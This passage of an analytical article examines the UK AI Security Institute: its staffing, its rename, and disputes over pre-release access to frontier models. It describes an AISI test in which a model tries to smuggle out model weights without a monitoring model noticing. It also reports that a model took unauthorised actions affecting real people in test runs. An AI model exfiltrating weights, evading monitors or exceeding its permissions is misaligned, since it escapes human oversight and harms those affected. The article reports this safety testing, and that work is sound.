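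Such moves can also become political. Matt Clifford, who designed the government's AI strategy, took a job at Anthropic in 2026 while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of ambitious research. The chair of the Commons science committee raised a possible conflict of interest, and Clifford resigned as chair of the agency, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). A junior engineer is far less prominent than Clifford and is unlikely to attract a committee's attention.

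Someone on a fixed-term contract can face both problems at once, because their salary stops on a known date whether or not their next job has been approved. It makes sense to start the approval process months before the contract ends. A fixed term matters little to someone on leave from a university or company with a job to return to. It matters much more to someone who has resigned from a permanent post or whose research will take five years. Two of the three Turing posts were also fixed-term, so this drawback is common in public research.

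### From "safety" to "security"

Some researchers worry less about the terms of employment than about whether AISI will keep working on the risks they care about. They had reason to question this when the institute was renamed in February 2025. Kyle told the committee that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and he left those subjects to other programmes in his department. He added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed.

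Ministers and AISI's chair played down the change. Kyle said the institute's work "will not change", and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start (Sims, *UK’s AI Safety Institute “recast” to become UK AI Security Institute*). Hogarth's account slightly oversimplifies, because in 2023 his taskforce brought in the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to develop "social evaluations" of frontier models, alongside its work on weapons and cyber attacks.

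Researchers who study discrimination should look elsewhere, because the government has dropped bias from AISI's work. There is a serious objection to that decision. Systems that unfairly reject job applicants or benefit claims do harm today, and AISI is the team best equipped to test models before release. But AISI has limited staff, and it is reasonable to use them on severe risks that a government body is unusually well placed to study. AISI still works on some social questions, and its listed research areas include manipulation by AI and the effects of AI's spread through society.

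AISI still works on alignment. Kyle's letter warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Three months later, AISI published a research agenda with alignment and control as one of its three priorities (techUK, 2025). The section on autonomous systems describes 50 tests of whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) while doing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it. This test examines what a model might do itself, so AISI's interests extend beyond misuse by criminals and hostile states.

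The £27 million fund is stronger evidence of support for alignment work than any minister's assurance, and in October 2026 the AI Security Institute was still advertising for a workstream leader under the heading "Alignment". The greater danger to this work now may be the loss of the people who led it. Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau are all founders of Resolution, and more of AISI's alignment researchers have followed them there. The budget also faces some outside pressure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder because that would overstretch its technical staff. If ministers agreed, the Alignment Project would be an obvious cut.

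### Where former staff have gone

Public departures offer little evidence of discontent. Irving left for family reasons and remains an adviser. When his co-founders argue for independence, they argue against working for an AI company and don't accuse the government of holding them back. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the only researcher Hogarth found in 2023, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years advising on technology policy (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024).

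Strategy staff can leave for senior jobs too. Brigit Goebelbecker spent two years helping AISI's executives set priorities as it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, she was to become the foundation's first chief executive in October 2026. Her move should reassure policy applicants who fear that they will struggle to leave the civil service, at least if they are happy to work for a non-profit.

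These are a handful of prominent people, and unhappy former officials have good reasons to keep quiet, including their duty of confidentiality and the hope of working with the government again. Applicants will learn more if they find two or three people who recently left the team they hope to join and ask them in private why they left.

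## Whether the institute has enough access and influence

Hogarth and Irving both assumed that AISI would see models early and that companies or ministers would act on what it found. Both assumptions became more doubtful in 2026. Anyone choosing between AISI and an AI company has to judge how far they hold, because a company's own researchers don't need another organisation's permission to study its models.

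### How AISI gets models

AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to evaluate their models, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. The agreements are voluntary, and AISI has no legal remedy if a company declines to hand over a model.

In June 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had still not let the institute test a model before release.

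Two years later access was much better. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said AISI had tested over 30 models, but not how many it had tested before release. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI had relied on goodwill alone to get this access. Mythos has unusually strong hacking abilities, and Anthropic offers it only to approved organisations. Fable is the version with safeguards, meant for general release.

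### The export control of June 2026

That access depended on the US government as well as on Anthropic. In June, after raising concerns that users could get round the models' safeguards, the US Commerce Department issued a directive that Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called rare. One peer told the Lords that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. The company withdrew both models worldwide, including in the United States.

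The same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold). By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) was describing a general shift of power over new models from the companies to the administration.

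It is unclear whether AISI kept access to Mythos and Fable while the order was in force. The order covered foreign nationals, so on its face it applied to a British government body. When peers raised the subject on 16 June, the minister replied that AISI had tested both models before launch and that the government was in touch with Washington. She did not say whether AISI could still use them.

The United States later lifted the restrictions. AISI had already finished its pre-release tests, so the order probably did limited damage to its work, but it set a worrying precedent. In July the Commons science committee warned that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies, as MLex reported.

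### The White House request of September 2026

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Only certain US organisations could use the model, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. The Financial Times broke the story, which prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

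A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) noted that the administration was then weighing the cybersecurity risks of increasingly capable models.

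A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". If so, US agencies must have finished with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra very early, because AISI was testing it in the week of its launch.

| Model | Developer | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI test it before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | by mid-June | Yes |
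| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | Tested in launch week |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Unconfirmed |

Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. Politico reported that it did, and de Zoete acknowledged that AISI lacked access to the company's model. Anthropic declined to comment. The evidence on OpenAI is weaker. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get either company's September releases, but he relied on Politico's account of the request, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The press named no other company as having withheld a model.

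On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news the next day. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the newspaper reports of the decision and of its reversal. Anthropic had been holding back Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, so the gap for that model was at least 40 days. The reversal allows companies to share their models with AISI but doesn't require them to.

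This matters most to staff who test models for hacking or biological risks, because a few weeks' delay can mean that the developer launches a model without the results of their pre-release tests. AISI can test the model later if it's public, but Mythos 5.1 wasn't. Staff who work on freely downloadable models, safety cases or testing software are much less affected.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to build on its less exposed work. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri think could become the industry standard. They also suggest research on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They think AISI could act as an honest broker in such technical fields because it belongs to neither AI superpower, but they warn that it faces growing competition from other public bodies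 and American non-profits.

### What companies do with the findings

Narayan told Parliament that AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes" in models before deployment, but he gave no example. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Their source is the annual report of DSIT, AISI's parent department at the time, so they don't provide independent evidence for the government's claim.

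The launch of Mythos and Fable reflects less well on the institute. In the June exchange, a peer said that AISI had found ways round both models' safeguards, including weaknesses that might let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister did not dispute this, but said the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on protecting themselves.

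Neither speaker said what Anthropic did with the findings, so it may have fixed the worst problems first. But the US government then raised its own concerns about the safeguards, and both models became unavailable within hours. Only the US government could force a company to act, whether or not it had found the same weaknesses as the UK government.

AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of testing, described safeguards as improving, though every system tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. AISI had worked with companies on those safeguards and deserves some of the credit, but the companies also had their own reasons to improve them, and nobody has measured how much AISI contributed.

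There is better outside evidence that AISI finds real problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. AISI had conducted the runs with internet access switched on.

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed it. The conditions favoured the models, since their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, the pace is alarming, because no model had beaten AISI's much easier network until April.

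AISI says the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models for cyber risk. OpenAI had already given Astra that rating when it launched the model in September, so AISI was checking a company's unfavourable judgement of its own product. That is useful to a minister, who would otherwise have to rely on OpenAI's assessment alone. Disagreeing with a company that had rated its model as safe would be a harder test of AISI's influence. The December result suggests that OpenAI was co-operating after the September dispute, since it presumably supplied the versions without safeguards.

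Technical staff produced these findings, but policy staff play a larger role in turning them into something people outside AISI can use, such as the guidance it published with the National Cyber Security Centre on preparing cyber defences for frontier AI.

### What ministers do with the advice

AISI's influence on ministers is easier to see. On 29 November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks. The next day he read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He published the full letter that afternoon.

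According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. AISI believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. It also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

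Burnham used the occasion to announce a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He wants humans to keep control of AI, developers to be open about risks, independent experts to check their work, and the technology to serve the public good. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

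The letter probably caused less of this than the order of events suggests. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him on AI, points out that his committee had set out many of the same principles a fortnight earlier. Burnham credited AISI, the companies and other leaders together. His office also mentioned £500 million of new money, but that was already in the Budget. It covers cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, as well as frontier AI testing.

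So the letter looks like support for a position Burnham was already moving towards, but it is still good evidence of influence. He called AISI "a global asset", and few outside groups could expect a prime minister to read their judgement to Parliament a day after receiving it.

The episode also shows how easily a technical caveat can get lost. AISI had said it was highly uncertain how far AI would go in building its own successors. Burnham added that the prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months", and the Reuters story in The Straits Times then attributed those words to AISI's letter, although the transcript shows they were his own. Researchers can supply the evidence and state its limits, but making sure a minister repeats those limits takes good policy staff. The letter depended on both groups, though neither of the directors who sent it made his career as a researcher.

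AISI has handled Parliament less well. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, the committee's chair complained that AISI had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", he wrote. According to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), AISI appeared before the committee on 13 October, on the last panel of the day, after the AI companies. The institute had changed directors over the summer, which may explain the delay. But AISI has no legal powers, so it needs allies in Parliament, and winning them is a job for policy staff.

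AISI has a strong reputation abroad. In May, a New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), described it as a model for countries facing AI's emerging risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) says AISI plays an important role in leading the international network of such institutes, but argues that British policy as a whole had moved away from safety to match American priorities.

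AISI's influence abroad also depends on other governments, however good its reputation. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China on board. AISI staff could therefore do excellent work on the new standards and see it have no effect, for reasons outside their control.

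### Whether AISI will get legal powers

Ministers have repeatedly avoided committing to statutory powers for AISI. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would grant them, Feryal Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention powers for AISI. Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave much the same answer that October to a question about binding regulatory functions. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records a speaker in the Lords complaining that the government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then stalled. That June, another peer asked for a power to delay or prevent dangerous launches, and the minister again pointed to the existing regulators.

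The tone softened in the autumn. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026), by then minister for AI, said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed ten gaps in British regulation, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of a power to stop. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, written for The House magazine, Taylor (2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

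No government bill yet offers AISI what the committee wants. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill tightens security rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, but the Prime Minister's Office mentions no power over AI models in its summary of the bill. According to Jones, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make it illegal to build superintelligent AI in Britain and require ministers to monitor and limit systems that might lead to it. The campaign group ControlAI drafted that bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed it as a private member's bill. Such bills seldom become law without government support. Burnham's principles include independent checks on developers, possibly by experts working inside the companies, but for now he is only asking the companies to co-operate.

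There is a reasonable case for leaving AISI as it is. Its minister in the Lords attributed its early access to the respect developers have for it, and a company may show more to a partner than to an inspector who can block a launch. The case was stronger before September, when a request from the White House outweighed the companies' goodwill. A power to demand models would help if a company refused for its own reasons, but much less if the US government refused, because a British law can't release an American company from an American export ban.
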